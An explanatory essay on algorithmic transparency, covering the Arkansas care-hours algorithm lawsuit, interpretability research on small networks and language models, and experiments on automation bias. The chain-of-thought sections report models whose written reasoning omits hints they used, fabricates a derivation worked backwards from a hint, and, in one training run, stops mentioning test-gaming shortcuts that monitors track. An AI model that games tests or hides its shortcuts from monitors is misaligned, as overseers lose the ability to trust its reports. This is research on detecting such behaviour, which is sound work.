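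State officials argued that the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the new one was more objective. Recipients replied that there was little evidence of favouritism in Arkansas, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the program, adds that federal officials had approved it on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

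Ethel Jacobs of West Helena was 90, had advanced dementia, couldn't leave her bed and used a feeding tube. Aides washed, dressed and fed her while her son was at work. Under the new system her care fell from 46 to 35 hours a week. Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented her, reports that 47 per cent of the people in the program lost hours. The state said many others gained hours, but recipients complained that it couldn't produce data on either the increases or the cuts.

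Officials could not explain the cuts to the people affected, even though they had the algorithm and it was short enough to read in an evening. Jacobs's lawyers sued. During the three-day trial, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had invented the algorithm, discovered that a fault in the state's software had put Jacobs in a less severe category than she belonged in.

In terms of Creel's three kinds of transparency, the state had the algorithm but knew too little about the code meant to implement it. Anyone who worked through the 20 pages with Jacobs's answers would have put her in the right category and presumably given her more hours. If officials had given her family an explanation based on those pages, it would have been clear but false, because the computer hadn't performed the calculation it described.

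Such gaps are not rare. IHPI cites the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron on Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system in the mid-2000s, and pregnant women were among those wrongly denied Medicaid. The liver scheme had a brief lapse too. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an untested change was also introduced into the liver program and affected how many patients appeared on its lists of named candidates. The agency removed it eight days later. The published policy could have helped reveal either problem only if someone had compared it with what the software was doing.

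A readable rule is most useful for that comparison. Fries could recognise that Jacobs was in the wrong category because there was a right one to check against. If the software had been the only statement of the rule, nobody could have shown that it departed from the rule, although people might still have argued that 35 hours was too few.

### The inventor's washing machine

Around the same time, Idaho was in a dispute over its own formula, under which people had lost up to 42 per cent of their care funds. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and the case revealed that the state had built the formula on badly flawed data, most of which it had thrown away at the start. Officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results. Richard Eppink, the organisation's legal director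 in Idaho, concluded that a system isn't doing its job if it is too complex for the people it affects to understand.

Fries found that argument "really strange". He agreed that most people can't easily understand his algorithm but didn't see that as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said. A more complex system can account for more differences between people, and he thought the public should trust that "a bunch of smart people determined this is the smart way to do it".

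This is partly right. People rely on vaccines and aircraft that they don't understand, and a simple rule, such as giving everyone 40 hours, could serve Jacobs far worse than a complex one. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while the family of a woman with dementia has no equally clear sign of how many hours are correct, and the state can hardly learn it from her complaints. The comparison also assumes that the machine works. Jacobs's family could have trusted Fries and his colleagues completely and still lost hours because the software didn't follow their design.

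Fries also criticized the state. He had advised Arkansas to let existing recipients keep their hours or to change them gradually, and he recommends giving staff some room to adjust the results. He said officials ignored his advice and that what they did instead was "really stupid". He defended the algorithm as a way for states to share out the resources they have, but acknowledged that one could argue for giving everybody much more care. Studies can help show how to group people by their needs, but the number of hours each group receives also depends on how much the state is willing to spend, which research on patients cannot determine.

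Two courts ruled against Arkansas. In Jacobs's case, the federal judge D. Price Marshall found that the state had not given adequate notice of how its method for setting hours was changing. He ordered the state to restore her hours unless it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change. The ruling covered only her, but the state promised in court to fix the problem for all of the program's more than 7,000 members.

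Seven other recipients sued in a state court in January 2017, arguing that the state hadn't described the new method in enough detail when it adopted the regulation. The court soon barred the state from reassessing the seven and cutting their hours under the new system. In May 2018 it ruled that the public notice had failed to explain the nature and significance of the change, and it prohibited using the method for anyone in Arkansas until the state had adopted it properly. The state appealed.

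Both rulings were about notice, and neither decided how many hours of care a bedridden woman of 90 should have. Judge Marshall's order was still useful to recipients because it required reasons for a change in an individual's hours. A letter summarizing the 20 pages would not have been enough for Jacobs. To catch the mistake, her son would have needed to know which category the software had assigned her and which of her answers had led to it.

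## Neural networks whose weights are published

Brant Fries could see that the Arkansas software had put Ethel Jacobs in the wrong category because he had 20 pages of rules to compare it with. No such document exists for a large neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into how networks work, observes that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

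Some companies let anyone download the weights of their trained neural networks. People can then read every number and operation in the network, but nobody, including the company, has a written description of the procedure the network has learned.

### The case for and against "transparent"

An open-weight network is transparent in the narrow sense. The weights and the short program that runs them are the complete rule for turning an input into an output. Anyone with enough hardware can run the network on any input, record every intermediate number, and change a weight to see what difference it makes. They can also keep a copy that the developer can't secretly alter, whereas a bank's customers can do none of these things with the bank's software.

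The case against calling these networks transparent is that their weights don't show what people hope to find in a rule. A coefficient in the liver formula applies to a named quantity, such as bilirubin, but most weights in a large network connect one unnamed unit to another. Someone who read a billion of them at one per second would finish in about 32 years and still couldn't say what the network does with a loan application. In Creel's terms, the owner of an open-weight network has the code but doesn't know the algorithm, which is the reverse of Arkansas's problem of having the algorithm without knowing enough about the code.

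*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that this situation is permanent for the abilities people care about most. It accepts that we understand every step of the mathematics in a large language model (LLM), a network that produces text. But forty years ago programmers tried to write expertise down as explicit rules, and their "expert systems" weren't good enough. The paper concludes that whatever makes LLMs better must be the part that no readable rules can fully capture. This seems too quick, because the failure of expert systems shows only that people couldn't write the rules in advance. Someone might still be able to find them in a finished network, as researchers have done for at least one small network.

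### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's procedure from its internal computations. The network's task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it had to output their sum, minus 113 if the sum was 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13.

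*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the network was shown only examples, not the rules of addition. It soon got every training example right but did badly on all the others, like a student who had memorised the answers. Much later in training, it began to get unseen sums right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. It must have acquired a general procedure by then, and the researchers wanted to know which one.

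They began with the network's first step, which turns each whole number into a long list of numbers that look like noise. Using Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into regular waves, they found that a few waves account for most of the structure. The coordinates of a point on a circle are a sine and a cosine, which are waves of this kind, so the network had in effect placed the numbers around a clock face with 113 hours.

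The next step was to trace the two points through the network. On a clock, adding numbers means adding angles. The number 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. Their sum is 401.4 degrees, a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13. The network has only the sines and cosines of the angles, so it finds the combined point by multiplying and subtracting these values, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, instead of adding the angles directly.

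Finally, the network turns that point into an answer by giving each candidate from 0 to 112 a score, the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the combined point. The right answer scores 1, but on this clock its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several clocks that turn at different speeds. The table shows the effect with two clocks chosen for illustration. Counting up by one moves the first clock's hand by one hour and the second's by 41.

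| Candidate answer to 55 + 71 | Slow clock | Fast clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.651 | 0.347 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.849 | 1.835 |
| 24 | 0.819 | 0.998 | 1.817 |

The closest alternatives are now 10 and 16, and the gap has grown from less than 0.002 to more than 0.16. Adding more clocks widens the gap further.

The researchers also tested their account by removing waves from the network's computation. If the account is right, removing every wave except the few that matter should leave the network able to add, and removing only those few should ruin its ability to add. They repeated both measurements throughout training and found that the clock procedure had been developing gradually, well before the network got any better at unseen sums, so test results alone would not have revealed it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, judges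 the evidence for the clock account to be strong and notes that one can follow the computation through the network's weights.

So it is possible to recover a learned procedure, and this one is simple enough to explain to a teenager. But the researchers had unusual advantages. There were only 12,769 possible questions, and mathematicians already had the tools for describing addition on a loop. The researchers also knew exactly what the right answers were, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of a good summary or a sound medical answer.

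The explanation also doesn't necessarily hold for other networks trained on the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a later finding that transformers trained on modular addition use either this "Clock" algorithm or a less familiar one called "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract procedure that different networks share, which would help if it extended to other tasks. For now, a developer who retrains a network can't assume that the earlier explanation still applies.

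### A chip whose design was known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) questioned the belief that neuroscience mainly needs more data. Nobody can check whether an analysis of a brain has produced the right explanation, so they applied popular neuroscience methods, including the old one of removing parts to see what breaks, to a classic microprocessor. They could perform any experiment they liked on it, and engineers understand its workings at every level.

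The methods found patterns but didn't recover how the chip processes information. In one experiment, the researchers disabled transistors one at a time while the chip ran old video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each of these was part of a general operation, such as addition, that one game happened to need, so a natural label like "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

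The study is nearly ten years old and didn't test the methods people now use on networks. It still identifies a weakness in any experiment that only removes parts, since the result shows that a part matters but not what it does. The addition network is a better case because the researchers had a specific formula that predicted which removals would do damage.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

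Even when a formula passes its tests, other formulas may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the field's own standards. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

One of these networks had two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, which makes 18 connections. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network can do this with simple logical steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check for "first without second" and "second without first", and accept either.

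The researchers looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right outputs on their own, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then asked which logical step each unit in a circuit performs, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A made-up example shows how one network can have many interpretations. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the unit computes "or". If we count only 2 as "on", it computes "and". Both readings fit the unit perfectly, and the choice between them affects which readings are possible for the units after it.

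They also worked in the other direction, starting with a procedure and looking for places where the network might carry it out. To test a match, they replaced internal values with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicts. They tried only two procedures, and both passed this demanding test, in 159 different placements altogether.

When the researchers enlarged each layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. If anything, the circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped the largest circuits. Preferring simpler explanations didn't single one out either.

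Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. That gives some hope for large models, which perform many tasks relative to their number of units. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

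This ambiguity may not matter much for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the system, and they note that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics with different underlying entities but identical predictions. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour can use any explanation that lets her do it. The ambiguity is more serious for an official who has to write down why the system refused someone. She could choose among thousands of explanations that all pass the tests, and she could not use the weights to decide which one to send.

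### What the percentages measure

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers build a more readable stand-in for it. The model's own units are hard to work with because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce what large parts of a language model compute. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given text, and many correspond to something a person can name.

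A language model works by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. With up to 10 million features, the best stand-in for a small 18-layer model chose the same most likely token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The researchers used only prompts on which the original was right and less than 80 per cent confident, to leave out "boring" tokens. Including easy prompts would probably have raised the score. But the test also left out the original's mistakes, which a supervisor would most like to understand. Choosing the same token also doesn't prove that the stand-in works the same way, and Ameisen and colleagues say that it may use different mechanisms.

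To study a single prompt, researchers add corrections that make the stand-in's output match the original model's exactly, then draw a graph of which features influenced which. The graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. It may still leave hundreds of features with tens of thousands of connections, which a researcher then has to group and label by hand.

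In one of their examples, the small model is given the name of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its abbreviation, N. It correctly adds DAG. The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the letters D, A and G, but "National" hardly appears in it. The researchers suspect that this word affects the output mainly through attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words to draw on. Their method takes the attention pattern as given and doesn't explain it.

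When the team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, they gained what they considered satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure depends on the researchers' own judgement, but it is arguably the most useful of these figures because it comes closest to measuring the chance that an investigator will learn something.

Higher scores are possible, but a tool can account for most of the variation in a network's internal activity without showing what the network learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, a related tool for breaking that activity into features. They accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the variance in a small language model's activity, but did about equally well on an untrained copy, which had learned nothing.

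These percentages are shares of different things, and none is the share of a model's behaviour that people understand. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) fairly describes existing methods as providing partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make the models interesting.

### Reasoning in plain English

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This readable chain of thought appears to supply the missing statement of the model's rule. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique. They estimate that 21.7 per cent rely on the written reasoning as a true account of how the model works. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 do.

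Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 by combining several internal routes, one of which resembles a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its output describes the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description leaves out a route that the network used.

In other experiments, researchers change the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the change. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which the prompts included a hint such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose the suggested answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the reasoning acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They also cite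 other researchers' caution that such tests can overstate the problem, for instance because a hint might influence a model that also has good reasons for the same answer.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem, accidentally affected the written reasoning too. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew as fast as the signs of them, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

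A supervisor who tracked how often the reasoning discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving. But the penalty probably caused the drop, since such mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors, which is meant to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring.

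The reasoning is still useful, since even at the end of that run it mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety team takes credit for moving the field away from the view that unfaithful reasoning isn't worth using. The team's position makes sense if people treat the text as a source of leads. A sentence about cheating on a test is an excellent reason to investigate, but the absence of such sentences is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

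### One fault at a time

Optimists about interpretability can reply that nobody needs to understand a whole network to find a particular fault in it, and Barez and colleagues describe a case that supports them. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included a cosine of 0.8 and arrived at 4. When the researchers traced the internal computation, they found that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing the 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

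The researchers learned that the model had fabricated this derivation, although they still did not understand most of how the model worked. Someone without access to the weights could have removed the hint and run the model again to see whether the answer changed. That would have revealed the hint's influence but not the invented step. Barez and colleagues think only an internal examination would reveal the shortcut in 36 + 59, because nothing in the written account looks wrong.

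Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the May 2025 release of the company's tracing method for use on popular open-weight models, along with a website for exploring the graphs it produces. A university or a regulator can now look for faults in those models without the developer's permission. Only the developer can do this with a closed model, which is a good argument for publishing weights.

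But the researchers who caught the backwards derivation had planted the hint themselves, so they knew what to look for. A hospital that suspects its model of some unknown bias has no such clue. If the method gives a satisfying explanation for only about one prompt in four, a search that finds nothing can't show that the model is unbiased.

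## What people do when they are shown a transparent model

A person can learn a formula with two weights in about a minute, unlike the weights of a large neural network, which nobody can take in. Such a formula therefore allows a fair test of the next step in the argument, that people who are given an explanation of a decision can recognise when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, with 3,800 people in total and hypotheses registered before each one.

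### A third bathroom

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with a model to help them. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. With one exception, everyone with a model also saw the same predicted price. The model was presented differently only in whether it used two of the facts or all eight, and whether its coefficients were visible.

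The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, it predicts $1,015,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, they judged twelve new ones. People with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The table shows the average results for the first ten of the twelve new apartments, which were ordinary.

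| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | | | $331,000 |

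People who saw the two coefficients were much better at predicting the model's output, but they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. They improved on their unaided guesses but would have done even better by copying the two-feature model, whose errors on these ten apartments average about $178,000.

Copying the model's price was a bad idea for the last two apartments. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, whether or not that makes sense for the apartment. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million.

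On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. The test statistics correspond to a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the coefficients would be closer to the inflated price about 55 per cent of the time. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, in case Manhattan prices had confused participants. The difference grew to about 0.34 standard deviations, which means the person who had seen the coefficients would be closer to the inflated price about 60 per cent of the time.

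For the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the coefficients didn't significantly change how far people moved from the model's price in either experiment. But people who saw the coefficients missed the real selling price by more than people who didn't, and people with no model did better than people with one.

These effects are modest, but they are the opposite of what the researchers expected. The people who understood the model best were somewhat worse at rejecting its mistakes. People with hidden coefficients apparently assumed that the model would adjust for a strange layout, so they predicted too low an output. This misunderstanding of the model may have helped them judge the apartment more accurately.

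The researchers, however, did find the flaw by reading the visible coefficients. They saw that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments around that, which they remark would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for inputs that would make the model fail, while the participants were trying to price twelve apartments.

### What the coefficients distracted from

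Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The first was anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number the person has already seen. In the first two experiments, people could still see their own guess at the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate, and those who understood the model had guessed higher. The second was information overload, as the coefficients may have drawn attention away from the unusual number of bathrooms.

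In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, visible coefficients made no significant difference to how well people corrected the model's mistakes. Perhaps people had already noticed the bathrooms when they looked at each apartment on their own. But the number left on the screen was now their own first estimate, so a change in the anchor could also explain the result.

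The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two explanations. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's bad prices than people who didn't, by about 0.36 standard deviations. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant.

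"Overload" seems a strong word for the effect of two coefficients and a constant. The researchers did not track where participants looked, so the evidence for overload is indirect. The experiment does show that people overlooked a visible fact more often when the formula was beside it, and that pointing out the fact largely fixed this. The model with eight visible coefficients also produced the worst results in every column of the table, as one would expect if overload were the cause, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

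The warning worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. They suggest that in practice a second model could detect unusual cases. Such a model might have flagged the apartment with a third bathroom, but it would probably have done little to prevent the British liver score's errors, which affected ordinary patients with cancer.

### How long a rule takes to check

The number of features is only one thing that can make a readable rule hard to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several other factors in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote short sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or illness.

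In three tasks, participants worked out what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk but analysed only 367, mainly because the others hadn't passed a set of three practice questions. They thought these people had rushed through the task for the money. Some may also have found the rules hard to follow, but it isn't possible to tell from the data how many.

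Introducing new concepts into the rules added about 20 seconds to each answer. Making the rules longer added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in several rules added a few seconds at most. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a recurring condition was given a name, as a lawyer might do with "the Borrower", than when it was written out each time, although the researchers had expected naming to make them faster.

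None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty probably slowed them down instead. An extra 20 seconds per application would add almost 17 minutes for a bank employee checking fifty applications.

People made more mistakes when asked whether changing a fact would change the recommendation than when asked for the recommendation itself. In the experiments on rule length, the odds of a correct answer were only about a fifth as high for the first kind of question. This is unfortunate, because refused applicants ask that kind of question, such as "would it have helped if I had ordered less furniture on account?"

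Even in the checking task, people judged only whether a recommendation followed from the rules, not whether the rules were good for the aliens. A reviewer who made no mistakes on this task could work through the old liver formula line by line and correctly confirm that it gave a patient with cancer a low score.

### Seeing which words counted

An explanation can also change how much people trust a system, though not always in proportion to how well the system works. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a meter that rates the mood of a piece of writing from negative to positive on a scale from 0 to 100. It uses a linear model with weights for 600 words, and its ratings are off by about 16 points on average.

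In the main study, 41 people wrote about an emotional experience. All of them saw the meter move as they typed. For some, the program also coloured each word the model used, green for positive and orange or red for negative, which revealed nearly everything about how the model worked. Afterwards, people rated the mood of their own text and the accuracy of the meter.

Without the colours, people thought the meter was less accurate the further its rating was from their own, with a correlation of −0.90. With the colours, the correlation was −0.18, which was not significant. According to the fitted model, the colours lowered the accuracy rating by 1.4 points when the meter's rating matched the person's own exactly, and raised it by almost 1.8 points when the two ratings were three points apart.

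Some of the people unsettled by the colours had learned something true about the model. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw the program treat "thrilled" as very positive. The model does ignore context, and a supervisor should want to know that even when the total happens to be right. It is more worrying that people whose own judgement disagreed with the meter thought more highly of it once they could see how it worked, although its ratings were no more accurate. The study had only 41 participants and they had nothing at stake, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but there is a plausible danger that supervisors will become more forgiving of bad results after reading the reasons for them.

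People may also overestimate how well they understand a system, which is called an illusion of understanding. In Springer and Whittaker's first study, with twelve students, only half of those who saw just the meter worked out roughly how it operated. One thought it might be responding to tone. In the larger study, one participant decided it measured typing speed. Showing the words cleared up misunderstandings like these, but explanations can also create false confidence. Springer and Whittaker cite earlier experiments in which people rated random outputs as moderately accurate, and in which animations that only looked like transparency made people overconfident in a system that was making errors.

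The apartment experiments show a slight sign of the same thing. In the first, people who saw the two coefficients rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature model. They didn't follow its predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment. Asking people how well they understand or trust a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they catch its mistakes.

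### When the machine is wrong and the expert knew better

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Most experiments measure only the first kind of error, which is easier to test.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers. The share fell less among the most experienced readers, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

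Other recent experiments found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, automation bias occurred in about 7 per cent of cases, and the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to tell. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants first identified an object themselves, then saw an AI's answer and could switch. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of cases in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other.

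These percentages aren't directly comparable. The radiologists' figures show how often they were right when the suggestion was wrong. The military study counted people who changed their first answer to match bad advice, so it would miss anyone whose first answer already matched the AI's. Making everyone commit to an answer first may also have reduced the bias.

Part of the problem may be how people treat advice in general, whether or not it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. Similarly, in their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told one group that the predictions came from a human expert. That group followed the predictions about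 as closely as the people who thought they came from a black-box model.

Measuring accuracy alone can also hide the bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran a web experiment with 290 people to compare a design that recommended an answer with a hypothesis-driven design, which helps people weigh evidence for possible answers without telling them which to choose. People performed equally well with both, but they required less evidence before making a judgement when they were given recommendations, and this changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were just as susceptible as novices.

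Suppose two loan officers each get 20 decisions wrong out of 100. One refuses ten good applicants and accepts ten bad ones, while the other refuses sixteen good applicants and accepts four bad ones. A bank that checks only the total would see no difference between them, even though the second officer refuses six more good applicants.

### Recruiters who could see the bias

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested professionals with an AI whose explanations showed that it was discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants.

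The applicants were 528 real people who had each taken two tests. For the hiring test, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending test, they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had help from a "fair" AI that used only age, education, income and an interview score. The rest had a "generic" AI that also used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, such as two plus signs for being male and two minus signs for being female. The researchers also warned the generic group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

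The professionals largely ignored both AIs. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most of them would have earned more money by following either AI than they did with their own choices. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

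But even advice that people mostly ignored could affect the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted choices away from Italians. A small influence on each decision was enough to change which group was favoured, even though the advice was visible on the screen.

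This is the best evidence here about professionals who see explained recommendations, but it has two limits. Every AI group saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped or hurt compared with a recommendation alone. And because pay depended on the applicants' performance, some people may have recognised the discrimination and gone along with it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the researchers found that people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, so a clearer explanation would have made no difference to them.

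The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission group that published a summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The study's results support this conclusion for the kind of oversight it tested, in which one person chooses between two applicants with no colleague to consult and no rule about when to overrule the AI.

### Amateurs with nothing to lose

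A defender of transparency could reasonably object that many of these participants had no reason to care. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid them between $1.00 and $2.50 whether or not they noticed the third bathroom. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only lay people, with one type of model in one domain. A professional valuer would surely have found the apartment strange.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this objection. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias gave experts a task that fitted their work. When experts did realistic tasks and still showed the bias, it was much weaker.

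This is a good reason not to use the apartment results to estimate how often a doctor or loan officer would miss an error, but professionals can be misled too. Wrong suggestions badly misled Dratsch's radiologists, even though reading mammograms is their job. The Joint Research Centre's participants were also professionals, and they had money at stake. Results from lay people are also useful in their own right, because many people who receive explanations are applicants, patients or customers who have never seen the system before.

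Unlike most workplace studies, the apartment studies kept nearly everything except the presentation the same for everyone, so the presentation very probably caused the difference. They are good evidence that showing people a correct, simple formula can make them worse at spotting its errors, but weak evidence about how often this happens at work.

### Changes to the screen that helped

The experiments suggest several ways to make people better at catching mistakes, and few of them involve explaining the model more fully. The most promising for case-by-case decisions is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the model's. This removed the harm from visible coefficients in the third apartment experiment, but it takes longer because people have to do the whole task before getting any help.

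Warning people about unusual cases moved their estimates away from the bad prices by about a third of a standard deviation, whether or not they could see the coefficients. Making corrections easier may also help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If reviewers can accept a recommendation with one click but must justify a rejection in writing, they will therefore probably accept more recommendations, including wrong ones.

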